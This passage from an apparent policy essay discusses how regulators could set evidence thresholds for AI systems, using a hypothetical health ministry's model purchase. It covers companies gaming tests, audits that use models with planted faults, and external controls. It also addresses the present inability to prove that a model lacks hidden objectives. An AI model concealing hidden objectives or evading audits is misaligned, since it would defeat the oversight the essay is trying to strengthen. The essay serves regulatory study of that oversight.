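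A regulator could base such a threshold on R-BED, in which each piece of evidence lists the parts of the system it depends on. If the ministry's supplier replaces the language model, the test for offensive replies lapses. A test showing that ordinary access controls block access to patients' files can remain valid, because it doesn't depend on the model. When a smaller change requires a retest, the old evidence can support the existing permission until a deadline but can't justify giving the system more authority. The rules don't yet cover a series of small changes that add up to a large one. The default table covers changes to the system but not flaws discovered in the test itself, so a regulator would have to add those.

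Under R-BED, a supplier that suspects its model would fail a test can be better off if the test is inconclusive. A refuted important claim blocks full use, but an unresolved one does so only if it concerns a severe or irreversible harm or a prohibition. The regulator could remove this incentive by treating an unresolved claim as refuted whenever a cheap and adequate test exists, or by running the test itself and charging the supplier.

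A developer could also narrow the claim until it was easy to prove. For example, proving that "the model gave no offensive replies to these 300 questions" requires no statistics. The ministry can prevent this by listing the claims that the intended use requires and leaving the supplier to provide evidence for them.

A similar problem affects Kaur's proposal that developers declare when clean tests can't certify a category. Declaring this is honest, but a company could use it as an excuse to offer weaker evidence. The substitute evidence needs its own standard, but Kaur has worked out the statistical limits only for test results.

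Once a permission depends on an indicator, companies will try to improve the indicator. *AuditBench*'s models are public, so an audit firm could train its staff and software on them and report an excellent detection rate that didn't carry over to new faults. The outside body would need to keep its models with planted faults secret and replace them regularly. Kaur recommends the same for test questions, and Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria in general against gaming. Developers can't check whether a secret test is fair, but an independent panel could review it for them.

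The last difficulty is that a developer can estimate training compute before it builds a model but can't know how well auditors will be able to test the finished system. The regulator and auditors can still settle much of the standard early. The tolerable rate determines the number of trials, the regulator can specify access and independence requirements, and auditors can measure their detection rates on existing models. The regulator could also publish a list of claims that no current method can support. The ministry's supplier would then know before training that tests alone wouldn't show that the system had no hidden objectives.

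### When the evidence falls short

What should happen to a system with an unresolved claim depends on the harm, and on whether anything besides the model can prevent it.

The mildest response is to permit a narrower use. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a system that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Evidence of accurate detection justifies using it for that task, but using it to guide treatment would require more evidence. The ministry could let its model answer questions but not open patients' files. A hidden objective could then do less damage, though the model's answers could still mislead people.

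Another response is to require stronger safeguards. When a claim about severe harm is unresolved, R-BED allows restricted use only if a control outside the model blocks the route to that harm. Limiting the service to 5% of users wouldn't qualify, because those users would face the same danger.

The operator also has to show that the control works, and small tests can overstate its effect. In R-BED's hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and one of 80 with it, a 24-fold difference. But the highest plausible rate of harm with the control is 0.41 times the lowest plausible rate without it, so the operator can safely claim only to have cut the rate by a little more than half. Few companies offer such proof in advance. Stelling and colleagues scored one framework at 25% on this point because it left the decision to an internal advisory group.

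Monitored release works for minor harms that happen often enough to measure. Suppose the testers had found five offensive replies in 1,000, which leaves the claim about offensive replies unresolved. The ministry could open the service in one region, review another 1,000 randomly chosen replies and find five more. Ten in 2,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.85%, or 0.89% after allowing for the raters, and the claim passes. Monitoring can't resolve the claim about catastrophic assistance. At 100 relevant requests a month, three million trials would take 2,500 years, and the first failure could be the disaster the ministry wanted to avoid.

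Refusal is reasonable when the harm would be severe or irreversible and nothing outside the model could stop it. A downloadable model that might help someone make a nerve agent could fall into this category. The ministry's medicine service probably wouldn't, if its filters and account checks had passed their own tests. A threshold that required refusal for every unresolved claim would ban almost all capable models, because nobody can currently prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

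### Who would pay for better tests

These consequences also determine whether developers invest in testing. Suppose a restriction costs the ministry's supplier €1 million a month in lost sales, and a test that could get the restriction lifted costs €200,000 (both figures are invented). The supplier will pay for the test if it expects to pass. If the only consequence is an extra page in a report, it probably won't. The benefit has to depend on a conclusive result, because a supplier rewarded for spending alone could buy poor tests.

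A harsh rule gives companies good reasons to buy tests that already exist. It gives them less incentive than one might expect to invent tests for the hardest claims, where no adequate test exists. A supplier could spend years looking for a way to detect hidden objectives and fail. If it succeeded, its competitors could use the method too. Lobbying against the rule or selling the model elsewhere might be cheaper.

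Seth and Sankarapu describe a further obstacle they call an incentive gradient. Companies want to release quickly, governments want their industries to compete, and simple tests are easier to run than deep ones. Once a law accepts the simple tests, later laws tend to copy it. They present this as a reason to expect the problem to persist, not as a proven cause. If they are right, the first version of an evaluability threshold will be hard to tighten, so it should include a review date.

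Public money could pay to develop the missing methods. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that would make their two highest assurance levels feasible. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and investigator so that others could improve on the results. A regulator could fund this work with a levy on developers, which would make competitors share the cost of methods they all use.

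### Combining compute and evidence

A direct threshold would apply to every system for which someone makes a covered safety claim. A hybrid would use an easily measured proxy, such as training compute, to select the models, and would use the evaluability criteria to decide what evidence counted.

| | Direct threshold | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide evidence | Anyone making a covered claim | Developers above the proxy line |
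| When a developer knows it is covered | When it chooses a use and a claim | Usually before training |
| Main gap | Developers may avoid making claims | Dangerous models below the line |
| Work for the regulator | Could involve thousands of systems | A much shorter list |

The hybrid is easier to introduce because the EU and several American states already have the proxy thresholds. When the ministry's supplier gave notice that its model would use 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the regulator would reply with the claims the supplier had to support and the evidence each one needed. The supplier of a harmless model above the threshold still has to provide evidence, though much of it may be easy to provide, and the model stays on the market if the evidence is good.

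Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are already a partial hybrid. A proxy, the developer's closeness to the state of the art, determines how thoroughly auditors investigate, but the proposal doesn't specify what happens if they still can't decide.

The hybrid's main weakness is that it misses specialised models such as ESM3, which may be dangerous but fall below the compute threshold. A second trigger based on use could cover some of them. The ministry could require evidence for any system that reads patients' files, regardless of training compute, and a biosafety regulator could do the same for tools that design proteins. A direct threshold may already be practical for purchases like the ministry's, because the buyer knows how the system will be used, can list the harms it cares about, and can refuse to sign until the supplier provides the evidence.
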